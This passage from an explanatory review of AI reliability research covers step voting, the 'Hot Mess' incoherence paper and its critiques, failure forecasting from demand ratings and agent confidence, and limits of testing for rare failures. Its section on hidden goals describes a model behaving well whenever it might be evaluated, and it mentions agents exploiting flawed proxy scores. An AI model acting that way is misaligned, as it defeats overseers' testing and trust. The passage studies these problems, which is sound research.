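|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 195 | 224 | 255 | 288 | 323 |
| Solved with one answer per step | 0% | 36% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Solved with voting | 20% | 100% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Solved with LEAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

Voting solved every puzzle with 224 moves but only a fifth of those with 195, so the number of moves could not have predicted which sizes would fail. Most steps were almost always right, but on a few hard ones more than half of the answers were wrong. In the typical error, the model chose the correct move but wrote one checker too many in a long row of identical letters. These are common-cause errors, like those of the programs that all implemented the same wrong interpretation of an unclear description.

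An average accuracy doesn't show this problem. Suppose a model is always right on 194 steps and wrong 55% of the time on one other. Its average accuracy is 99.7%, so with a lead of three votes the formula would predict almost certain success. The true chance of success is 35%, lower than the 45% without voting, and with a lead of ten it falls to 12%. A developer using the formula therefore needs the accuracy on the hardest steps. Meyerson and colleagues tested 10,000 random steps, and a sample of that size has about a 1% chance of including any particular step out of a million.

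Pushkin and Abbé's own method, LEAD, has the model predict a hard step from more than one position. If the first votes disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one. The system discards predictions that conflict with moves already made and counts the rest as votes on the current step. GPT-5.2 often got a hard step right when it started from an earlier position. Different models also struggled with largely different steps, so combining models might help.

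With o4-mini on 13 checkers, LEAD used nearly five times as many tokens as plain voting. It also depends on some disagreement among the first votes. At 17 checkers, GPT-5.2's first votes agreed on the wrong answer so often that the researchers had to draw 70 per step.

### Steps that are hard to separate

Voting on single steps also requires a task that can be divided into them. Hanoi is ideal because the position is short to describe, every correct answer looks the same, and nothing happens until the system accepts a move. If each call has to cover many steps, whole answers rarely match. Under Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, with 99% accuracy per step and a 95% target for the full puzzle, calls of 100 steps would cost about twice as much overall as single-step calls, and calls of 1,000 steps more than 10,000 times as much.

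Software and office work often lack these properties. Two correct changes to a program may have almost no lines in common, so counting votes would require some other way to recognise equivalent answers. The right change may depend on the whole codebase, and the list of steps may be unknown until the work is under way. Meyerson and colleagues had promising early results on multiplying large numbers when models also voted on how to divide up the task. They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided this way.

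## Whether errors on long problems are random or systematic

Voting works only if a model's mistakes differ from one attempt to the next. On Towers of Hanoi they mostly did, but on a few steps of Checkers Jumping, GPT-5.2 gave wrong answers more often than right ones. A developer would like to know in advance whether errors will be systematic or random. People who have seen a systematic error can learn to avoid it, for example by not giving a model a type of contract it always misreads. With random errors, they can only measure how often they occur or average them out over several attempts.

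Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how the mix of the two changes as models reason for longer. They ran each model many times on the same question and split its error into two parts. Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of the individual answers around that average:

error = bias² + variance.

They use "incoherence" to mean the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if the errors cancel out completely in the average. For a set of questions, they add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors. System A from the opening example, which always fails the same task, would score 0 if it failed in the same way each time. System B, which fails every task a tenth of the time, would score 0.9 if each task had only one possible wrong answer.

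### How the measure depends on accuracy

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability a and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Write the right answer as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1), so that the model's average answer is (a, 1 − a). The squared distance from this average to the right answer is

bias² = (1 − a)² + (1 − a)² = 2(1 − a)².

Each wrong answer has a squared distance of 2 from the right one, so the total error is 2(1 − a). Subtracting the bias leaves a variance of 2a(1 − a), and

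incoherence = 2a(1 − a) / 2(1 − a) = a.

The measure therefore rises as the model improves, even though the model still has only one way to go wrong.

The variance, 2a(1 − a), is also the probability that two runs disagree. Valentin and colleagues called that probability "incoherence" when they compared programs. Hägele and colleagues use the word for a share of the error.

The paper's main results use KL divergence instead of squared distance. KL divergence penalises a model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave the right answer. When models give a single answer, it is even more sensitive to accuracy than squared distance, as the table shows.

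| Chance of the right answer | Squared error, one wrong answer | Squared error, three equally likely wrong answers | KL, one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Hägele and colleagues repeated their analysis with squared error and found the same general patterns. They also used a third measure, the share of runs with a wrong answer. Its bias part is whether the most common answer is wrong, and its variance part is how often runs give a different answer from the most common one. These two parts don't add up to the total error when averaged over many questions, so the researchers did not calculate incoherence from this measure.

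The main results for the commercial models come from a format in which the model assigns a probability to every option. In this format, a model that assigns a probability of 60% to the right option in every run has no variance. The open Qwen3 models gave only a letter, so the effect in the table fully applies to them.

The most useful safeguard is to compare runs with nearly equal accuracy. Models were also less accurate on the questions that took them longer, which by itself would tend to lower incoherence, the opposite of the main finding.

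### Less consistent errors after longer reasoning

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, all from summer 2025 or earlier. They answered graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU) and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being shut down. They also attempted 500 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Each model attempted each question or repair at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, each model ran three times with each of ten sets of example questions in the prompt, so some of the variance there could come from the prompt, which a developer can keep fixed.

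Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how much a model wrote on average before answering, and software repairs by how many actions it took. Incoherence rose with length on all the tasks. On GPQA, the rise was nearly identical for Qwen3 models of every size, although the larger ones were more accurate. On the software repairs, o3-mini's incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply.

Wrong answer keys may explain part of this pattern, because the calculation assumes that every key is correct. If a key is wrong, a model that always gives the true answer appears to be purely biased. Models make few real errors on easy questions, so wrong keys could account for a large share of the errors there and make incoherence look low.

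Questions that made one model reason for longer tended to do the same for other models, even those from different developers, so a developer could use one model's reasoning lengths to guess where another's errors will be inconsistent. Human ratings of difficulty were a poor guide to reasoning length. Reasoning length also predicted incoherence better than model size did.

### Cause or warning sign

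Longer reasoning might cause inconsistent errors, or it might only be a sign of harder questions. To separate these explanations, Hägele and colleagues divided the runs on each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, on both GPQA and the software repairs.

In software repairs, each test either passes or fails, so the worked example applies exactly, and a test that passes in 70% of runs has an incoherence of 0.7. If incoherence rises while the average score stays the same, the pass rates must have become more even across tests. In their longer runs, models did worse on tests they usually passed and better on tests they usually failed.

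*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers another explanation for the multiple-choice results. A short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a longer one can make a plausible case for more. The variety of answers would then come from the questions, not from a failure in the model's reasoning.

Similar accuracy in the two halves also doesn't show that length has no effect on accuracy. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), accuracy on questions that a model could solve only some of the time peaked near or slightly below the average length of its correct attempts, and fell for much shorter or much longer attempts. Splitting the runs at the median length could hide such a peak, because each half would contain some runs near the peak and some far from it.

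Longer reasoning may not itself cause incoherence. In the closest thing to a direct test, Hägele and colleagues raised the models' reasoning budgets, a setting that makes them think for longer, and accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. An unusually long run therefore seems to be a warning sign, but forcing the model to stop earlier might not help.

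Reasoning length may be a better warning sign for some models than for others. *How Much Thinking is Enough* (2026) found that the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning reflected how much it struggled with a problem, while the length of Qwen3's mostly reflected a fixed tendency. The Qwen3 result is hard to reconcile with the rise in incoherence that Hägele and colleagues found in that model's longer runs, although the newer study used only three attempts per problem and compared only the correct ones.

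### Larger models and averaged answers

As Qwen3 models got larger, incoherence fell on easy MMLU questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 followed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 showed no rise on the hardest questions. Some of the rise could come from better accuracy alone, because a model that goes from always wrong to sometimes right becomes more incoherent by this measure.

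Averaging answers reduced incoherence, as theory predicts. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged its stated probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias stayed the same.

In the worked example where the model answers a 60% of the time, bias² is 0.32 and variance is 0.48. Averaging 16 answers cuts the variance to 0.03 and the total error from 0.80 to 0.35, but no amount of averaging gets the total error below 0.32. Voting does better here because the right answer is the most common one. But the incoherence of a set of questions doesn't show how many of them have the right answer as the most common one.

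Neither method suits an agent whose actions can't be undone.

### Networks trained to imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also ran a small experiment to test whether a model learns the right goal before it can pursue that goal reliably. They wrote a simple optimiser, a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by taking short steps downhill. They recorded 20,000 of its paths and trained networks with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict each step from the current position.

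Each trained network then followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Bias was the distance from the average end point to the true lowest point, and variance was the scatter of the end points. Larger networks had less of both, but bias fell much faster with size, so most of the remaining error was variance. Incoherence also rose with the number of steps. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps consistently.

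"Variance" has a different meaning in this experiment, where it refers to scatter across different starting points. Running a network twice from the same starting point would produce the same path, because the networks always chose the most probable next digit. Such errors are repeatable, and someone who mapped them could predict them.

Even a perfect imitator would have some variance, because the original optimiser takes fixed-length steps and so keeps stepping back and forth around the lowest point. How much this contributed to the result is unclear.

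### Industrial accidents or hidden goals

The question behind this research is whether a very capable AI would fail by consistently pursuing a goal nobody intended. Hägele and colleagues suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, had proposed this idea in 2023, according to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*.

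LessWrong user RobertM argued in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the experiments don't support this conclusion, partly because incoherence measures only the composition of errors. A model that almost never fails can have high incoherence and still pursue its goals effectively, while a broken model that always gives the same answer has zero incoherence. RobertM also criticised the paper's abstract for emphasising the cases in which larger models were more incoherent, and argued that a small network's bias in the optimiser experiment reflects a lack of ability, not a wrong goal.

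The researchers accepted part of this criticism. One of them replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that some of the writing had overstated the implications. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the paper's hasty accompanying blog post and revised the post, but defended the research. He argued that developers work hard to reduce the number of errors but not to change the mix of random and systematic ones, so the mix is worth measuring separately. He also pointed out that two of the three comparisons by intelligence or size showed a clear rise in incoherence.

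That count is weak support. One of the two is the optimiser experiment, and the other is a survey in which small groups of people ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence or coherence. The third comparison, which used actual language models, gave the mixed result.

The rise in incoherence with length is a real finding, at least for these models and tasks. A commenter on RobertM's post called it trivial, arguing that harder tasks bring more mistakes and mistakes are variance. But mistakes can also be consistent, as with the programs that all followed the same wrong interpretation. In the worked example, a harder question lowers incoherence.

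The measure is much less informative about hidden goals. Sohl-Dickstein notes that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would make consistent errors, which the measure would classify as bias. This is true only if the model acts on that goal during the test. If it behaves well whenever it might be under evaluation, its few visible errors could be entirely random.

The tasks also left out a major source of systematic error, poorly specified training objectives. Hägele and colleagues believe the objectives for their tasks were not meaningfully wrong, and they worry that bias would dominate where objectives are poorly specified, such as when agents learn to exploit a flawed proxy score. Their advice to put more effort into preventing this is sensible, but their experiments did not test how common such failures are.

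### Patterns in random failures

Failures that look random may have different causes and remedies. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, distinguishes between losing track of earlier information, never looking for available information, and acting wrongly despite having the information. It proposes rerunning the failed cases, first with the key information restated just before the decision, then with a prompt to look for more. Failures that persist in both tests would be of the third kind. The post predicts that most failures are of the first kind but reports no results. Failures of the last two kinds could also be quite consistent, in which case they would count mostly as bias.

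Some evidence suggests that agents' failures follow recognisable patterns even when their timing is random. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examines 515 model-task pairs in which some runs succeeded and others failed, so neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain the difference. It attributes many of the failures to the agent departing from the set of tools that successful runs normally use.

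In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), language models sorted the mistakes in failed runs into 88 predefined categories. The most common mistake was an overall strategy that could not solve the task. A developer could look for this mistake early in a run, but a mistake that is common across tasks may not recur every time a model attempts the same task. About 43% of failed runs had no single turning point.

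According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, signals that seem to predict failure mostly distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. Early in a run, they are barely better than chance at predicting which attempts at a given task will fail.

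## Predicting which tasks a model will fail

An average success rate can't show which tasks a model will fail. To predict this, researchers have looked for clues in the task, which they can examine before the model runs, and in the model's output, including its reply when asked how confident it is.

The simplest predictor of failure, how hard a task looks to people, turned out to be a poor one. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published in Nature in 2024, reported that the language models of the time failed on tasks that people judged easy, so users could not safely leave the answers to those tasks unchecked.

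### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasts for single tasks need to be calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches the actual success rate. Researchers measure calibration error by grouping tasks with similar confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size.

Forecasts also need discrimination, which is how well confidence separates successes from failures. The usual measure is the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

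Suppose three models each solve 14 of 20 tasks, and a user has time to check the ten results with the lowest confidence.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error (percentage points) | Discrimination | Failures the user finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every task | 0 | 0.50 | 3 of 6, on average |
| 90% on ten tasks, of which it solves nine; 50% on ten, of which it solves five | 0 | 0.74 | 5 of 6 |
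| 99% on the 14 it solves; 95% on the six it fails | 29 | 1.00 | 6 of 6 |

The model that always states 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks it failed. The model that never goes below 95% is poorly calibrated, but sorting its tasks by confidence finds every failure. A developer with past results can correct poor calibration by relabelling 95% as "probably wrong", but relabelling can't separate tasks that all have the same confidence.

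### Rating what a question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, collected 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks into a set called ADeLe. They rated each question on 18 scales instead of a single scale of difficulty. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to 5 or more. A nineteenth number is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

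In one example, every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E, and the question is what follows about A and E. The correct answer is that nothing follows. This question might rate 4 for logical reasoning but 0 for understanding other people's minds. A well-known puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for reasoning with numbers.

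The scale for time keeps length separate from the other demands. Ten easy additions take longer than one but need no more mathematical skill.

GPT-4o rated all the questions, using written descriptions of each level with three example questions. Five people also rated a sample of the questions and agreed on consensus ratings, which had an average correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, much like METR's time horizon. Zhou and colleagues estimate it using only questions that have no higher demand on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B's ability in natural science knowledge was 4.3, and it answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would push that accuracy below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. Some of the strongest models have abilities above 5, where there are few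 questions, so those values depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands can explain a failure as well as predict it. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low. Zhou and colleagues made their actual forecasts with random forests, classifiers that average the predictions of many simple decision trees. They trained a separate forest for each of 15 models, using the 19 numbers for each question and that model's record of right and wrong answers.

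### Familiar tasks and new benchmarks

They compared this predictor with two that use the wording of the question. One is a random forest that takes an embedding, a numerical summary of the words. The other is a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on the full text. Fine-tuning took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, while the predictor that uses ratings took four seconds on an ordinary processor.

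The easiest test used new questions from familiar tasks. For harder tests, the researchers withheld whole tasks or whole benchmarks from training. The table gives discrimination, followed by calibration error in percentage points, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Test questions | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 / 1.1 | 0.805 / 3.2 | 0.840 / 4.3 |
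| From new tasks | 0.810 / 2.2 | 0.740 / 4.7 | 0.788 / 7.5 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 / 3.7 | 0.480 / 11.4 | 0.692 / 12.1 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings separated successes from failures no better than the fine-tuned model did. They did better on unfamiliar tasks, where patterns in wording stopped helping or even led to wrong predictions. For GPT-4o on new benchmarks, the word embeddings had a discrimination of 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

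Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. When the questions came from new benchmarks instead of familiar tasks, discrimination for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. For o1, which reasons before it answers, discrimination fell from 0.85 to 0.71, hardly better than the fine-tuned model's 0.70. The ratings were still much better calibrated for o1, with an error of 1.5 points compared with the fine-tuned model's 9.5. Since today's leading models also reason before answering, o1's results are probably the better guide to what to expect from them.

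Suppose the forecasts for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, and a user wants to catch 80% of o1's failures. The user would also have to check about 26% of the correct answers on familiar tasks and about 52% on new benchmarks, so the forecasts save much less work there.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline partly to gaps in their collection, because many benchmarks include demands that the others don't. They hypothesize that wider coverage would restore performance on new benchmarks to the level for familiar tasks. They also had too few very hard questions, and the best models often succeeded even at level 5. Current models are much stronger than o1, so this shortage has probably become a bigger problem. The researchers propose a second set of scales from 5 to 10 for the hardest questions.

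These forecasts transferred well to new tasks and less well to new benchmarks. They are harder to apply to new models because each predictor learns from one model's results. A new model has to answer the questions before anyone can forecast its failures this way, although a smaller selection of questions produces nearly the same ability profile. The collection also contains few interactive tasks, so good results on it don't show that the ratings would work for an agent's longer tasks.

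### Asking agents how confident they are

In a Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence. They tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They dropped the other 24 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them. Dropping these tasks improved the agents' measured calibration, because a wrong answer key makes a rightly confident agent look overconfident.

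According to the paper, each agent attempted every task five times. After finishing, it reviewed the full record of its work and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. A low score can warn a user to check the result, but it comes too late to stop a refund or a deletion.

The study also measured outcome consistency, meaning how often repeated runs of a task end the same way. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half of them succeed.

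Rabanser and colleagues conclude that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of development, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, particularly in Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

The first of these conclusions depends heavily on the definition of reliability. An agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent, so early models get credit for failing predictably. The table shows how much this matters, using scores for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 from the τ-bench pages of the Princeton team's website, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

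| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | March 2024 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
| Successful runs | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Tasks solved in every run | 1 to 3 | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
| Tasks failed in every run | 16 to 18 | 7 or 8 | 2 or 3 |
| Calibration error (points) | 67 | 27 | 11 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

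The website doesn't list how many tasks a model solved every time or failed every time, but this can be worked out from its other scores. Those scores fit three runs per task, not the five in the paper. With three runs, a task scores 1 if all the results match and 1/9 if they don't. GPT-5.5's average of 0.829 over 26 tasks means 21 tasks had matching results and five did not, since (21 + 5/9)/26 = 0.829. It succeeded in 62 of 78 runs, which is possible only if it solved 18 or 19 tasks every time.

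Outcome consistency thus rose by less than a tenth in two years, while the number of tasks solved in every run rose at least sixfold. Rabanser and colleagues chose measures that separate reliability from capability, and their consistency measure is reasonable for that purpose. But a customer who needs every attempt to succeed has seen a large improvement, at least on these tasks.

GPT-5.5's remaining failures were also concentrated in particular tasks. On 21 of the 26 tasks, it got the same result in all three runs. If it had a 79.5% chance of success on every task, only about 13 would have had matching results. As with METR's tasks, one trial run is a good guide to the next run of the same task.

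The evidence on discrimination is weaker. GPT-5.5 failed only 16 runs, spread over seven or eight tasks, so its score of 0.72 is very uncertain. The paper is also inconsistent about τ-bench. Discrimination is improving according to the main text, but according to a figure caption, most models' confidence carried no information about correctness.

GAIA has more tasks and gives clearer results. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the most accurate agent succeeded in 79.2% of runs, but its discrimination was only 0.57, close to guessing. The least accurate agent succeeded in 12.9% of runs and had a discrimination of 0.73. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 62.8% of runs and had a discrimination of 0.76.

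Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the simulated customer in τ-bench may help agents judge their own success by reacting to what they do. GAIA's web searches provide no such feedback. If they are right, agents will be worst at recognising their own failures when nobody responds until the work is finished.

### Reworded requests and broken tools

Rabanser and colleagues also tested each task in five other wordings, which GPT-4o wrote in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In separate runs, they injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into tool calls with a probability of 0.2. Each robustness score is accuracy under the disturbance divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1.

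On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 for tool faults, while scores for rewording ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. The most accurate agent scored 0.88 for rewording, meaning its success rate fell from about 79% to 70%. As in the graded tests on arithmetic problems, resistance to one disturbance didn't guarantee resistance to another. The agent with the lowest score for rewording had a perfect score for tool faults.

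The researchers call it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but not with a change of phrasing. The tool test, however, was milder than a fault rate of 0.2 suggests. In the published pseudocode, the testing software retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent sees an error. These retries fail with probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, so the share of calls that return an error is

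0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021.

If the experiments ran this way, an agent that made ten calls had only about a 19% chance of encountering any error. High scores would then be unsurprising and would show little about how agents handle tools that often fail.

The rewordings sometimes changed the task. In one example from the paper, the original task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and the reworded task is to find the population of Paris, which removes a step of reasoning. Other rewordings may have made tasks harder or lost a detail, and the published scores don't separate the effects of these changes from real sensitivity to phrasing. The study is fair evidence that some agents are sensitive to how users write, but weak evidence that rewording hurts their performance more than broken tools do.

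Rewording generally did less damage on τ-bench, where GPT-5.5 scored 1.00, than on GAIA, where it scored 0.91. An airline agent has only a few permitted actions, so it often takes the same action even when it slightly misreads a request. On an open-ended question, a slight misreading can start a different search and affect every later step. A company that tests rewording only on tightly constrained tasks may therefore overestimate how well a model handles it on open-ended ones.

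The researchers acknowledge other limits. They used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and another harness could give different results. They set output randomness to zero where the model allowed it, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. Their choice of measures was also partly subjective.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

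One objection to this approach is that capable enough models will also be reliable, because a model that solves every task is perfectly consistent and can be perfectly calibrated by always stating 100% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep creating harder benchmarks as models improve.

The τ-bench counts support the objection more than this reply suggests. Across GPT-5.5 and its predecessors, the number of tasks solved on every attempt rose with accuracy. For someone who cares only about repeated success on a fixed set of tasks, greater capability has provided much of the reliability they need.

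Gains in capability have been less useful for finding the failures that remain. One agent on the GAIA leaderboard, less accurate than the top agent, succeeded in 68.5% of runs and had a discrimination of 0.80. Suppose a user accepts the half of each agent's results with the highest confidence and gives the rest to a person to check. If confidence again follows bell curves of equal width, about 87% of the accepted results from the less accurate agent would be right, compared with 82% from the more accurate one. The less accurate agent would then be the better choice for a user who can have half of the work checked, and the more accurate one would be better for a user who has to accept every result.

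### Warning signs in token probabilities

A model's token probabilities can show doubt, as can its stated confidence. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an even spread suggests that it could easily have continued differently. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) tested whether these probabilities can reveal a wrong answer, and how early.

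They calculated five measures of uncertainty, such as the gap between the two most probable tokens. They took the average and maximum of each over either the whole reasoning or only its beginning, from the first 128 tokens to the first 2,048. A simple classifier then used these ten numbers to predict whether the answer was wrong. They scored the classifier by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when warnings catch most failures with few false alarms. Random warnings score about the same as the failure rate.

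Thoria and colleagues describe two patterns. In a "committed failure", the model settles on a wrong approach early, so the beginning of its reasoning predicts failure better than the full reasoning does. In "persistent uncertainty", the model stays uncertain to the end, and the full reasoning predicts failure best. They classified 14 of 23 combinations of model and question set as committed and 9 as persistent.

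Looking only at the beginning raised the score slightly, by 0.013 when pooled across combinations (95% interval 0.005 to 0.020). This is probably an overestimate, because the researchers chose the best of several lengths for each combination. They also report a gain in all 14 committed cases, but this was guaranteed because a combination had to show a gain to count as committed.

Agreement between a model's repeated answers predicted failure much better than the token probabilities from a single answer. Thoria and colleagues had three models answer each of 198 graduate-level science questions 15 times. Agreement scored about 0.78 as a predictor of failure, while token probabilities scored about 0.42. Using both raised the score by 0.026 to 0.045 over agreement alone, but with so few questions, the gain for any one model could be chance.

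The experiment offers little evidence that token probabilities can expose common-cause errors, the mistakes a model repeats in every answer. In theory, token probabilities should be most useful for these errors, because agreement can't reveal them. But agreement was a much stronger signal than token probabilities for Gemma4-31B, the only one of the three models in the committed group, just as it was for the other two.

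Token probabilities may still save some computing. For Gemma4-31B, the researchers could skip repeated sampling on the 30% of questions where these probabilities indicated the most confidence, and miss almost none of the failures. For the two Qwen models, they could skip it on only about 20% of questions.

Thoria and colleagues trained and tested each classifier on questions from the same set, so the study doesn't show whether the warning signs transfer to new kinds of task. They also excluded combinations in which the model failed too rarely or too often for a dependable estimate. A developer with a highly accurate model would probably have too few failures to train the classifier on. The method also requires token probabilities, so it couldn't be used on Claude models, which did not expose them when the researchers ran their tests.

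## Forecasting rare failures from limited testing

Methods that learn from a model's past failures can't help when testing has produced none. The developer still has to estimate how high the failure rate could be.

### What a clean test proves

The formula for programs that all agree also applies to runs that all succeed. After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, 0.05^(1/n) is about e^(−3/n), or 1 − 3/n, so the limit is roughly

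3/n.

After 10,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million takes three million runs without a failure.

The rule holds only if the runs are independent. If the 10,000 runs are 100 prompts repeated 100 times each, and failure depends mostly on the prompt, the test is closer to 100 runs, and the limit is 3%. The tested queries must also be a random sample of the queries the model will get in use, and the model, its tools and its instructions must stay the same. The checker must also catch every failure, because missing half of them doubles the limit to 6/n.

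### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

Aviation engineers have faced this problem for decades. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this is not excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

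Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test life-critical software. A system that fails once per billion hours runs for an average of 114,000 years before its first failure. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this would take about 342,000 years without a failure, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

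Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by a different route. They show that for someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours without failing. The odds are therefore even that it will match its own clean record. By the same formula, a model with 10,000 clean runs has a 50% chance of completing the next 10,000 without a failure, but only a 1% chance of completing the next million.

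Fixing each fault as it appears does not avoid the limit. The most frequent faults tend to appear first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them helps less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from one test program and found that the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

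Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Errors that make versions fail together can also be too rare for testing to find. If they cause a failure once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably not show one.

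Language models are easier to test than aircraft because their runs are often short and developers can do many at once. Three million runs are therefore feasible, but judging three million outputs is harder. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that cheap simulation had made very long tests feasible for ordinary software too. The main doubt then became whether the testing system and its judgements of right and wrong could be trusted.

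### What engineers use besides testing

One alternative is to use the developer's track record. If a team's method has met the target on all n past projects, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success on the next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 92%, which is far too low to support a claim of one failure per billion hours.

Engineers also keep designs simple and change trusted ones in small steps. They can prove mathematically that a program matches its specification, but the specification may not match the real world. The guidance for airliner software sets no numerical limit on errors and instead calls for good development practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini argue in their later paper that good practice is evidence that software may have no faults, not that faulty software fails at some particular low rate.

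These arguments can also be wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, writes that the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents are very improbable "are so often wrong".

A more dependable option is to require less of the software. British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed a lower failure rate had to rely on separate protective systems. Replit's restriction on access to the production database follows the same logic. This approach is probably the easiest of these methods to apply to language models, whose behaviour nobody can fully specify or prove correct.

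### Measuring near misses

A test in which every output is acceptable doesn't show how close the model came to producing an unacceptable one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures this with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries may both get safe answers in a test even if the elicitation probability is one in a billion for the first and one in fifty for the second.

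Small open models often have some chance of giving a harmful response even when their most likely answer is safe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, and to 74.0% at least once when it answered each request 10,000 times.

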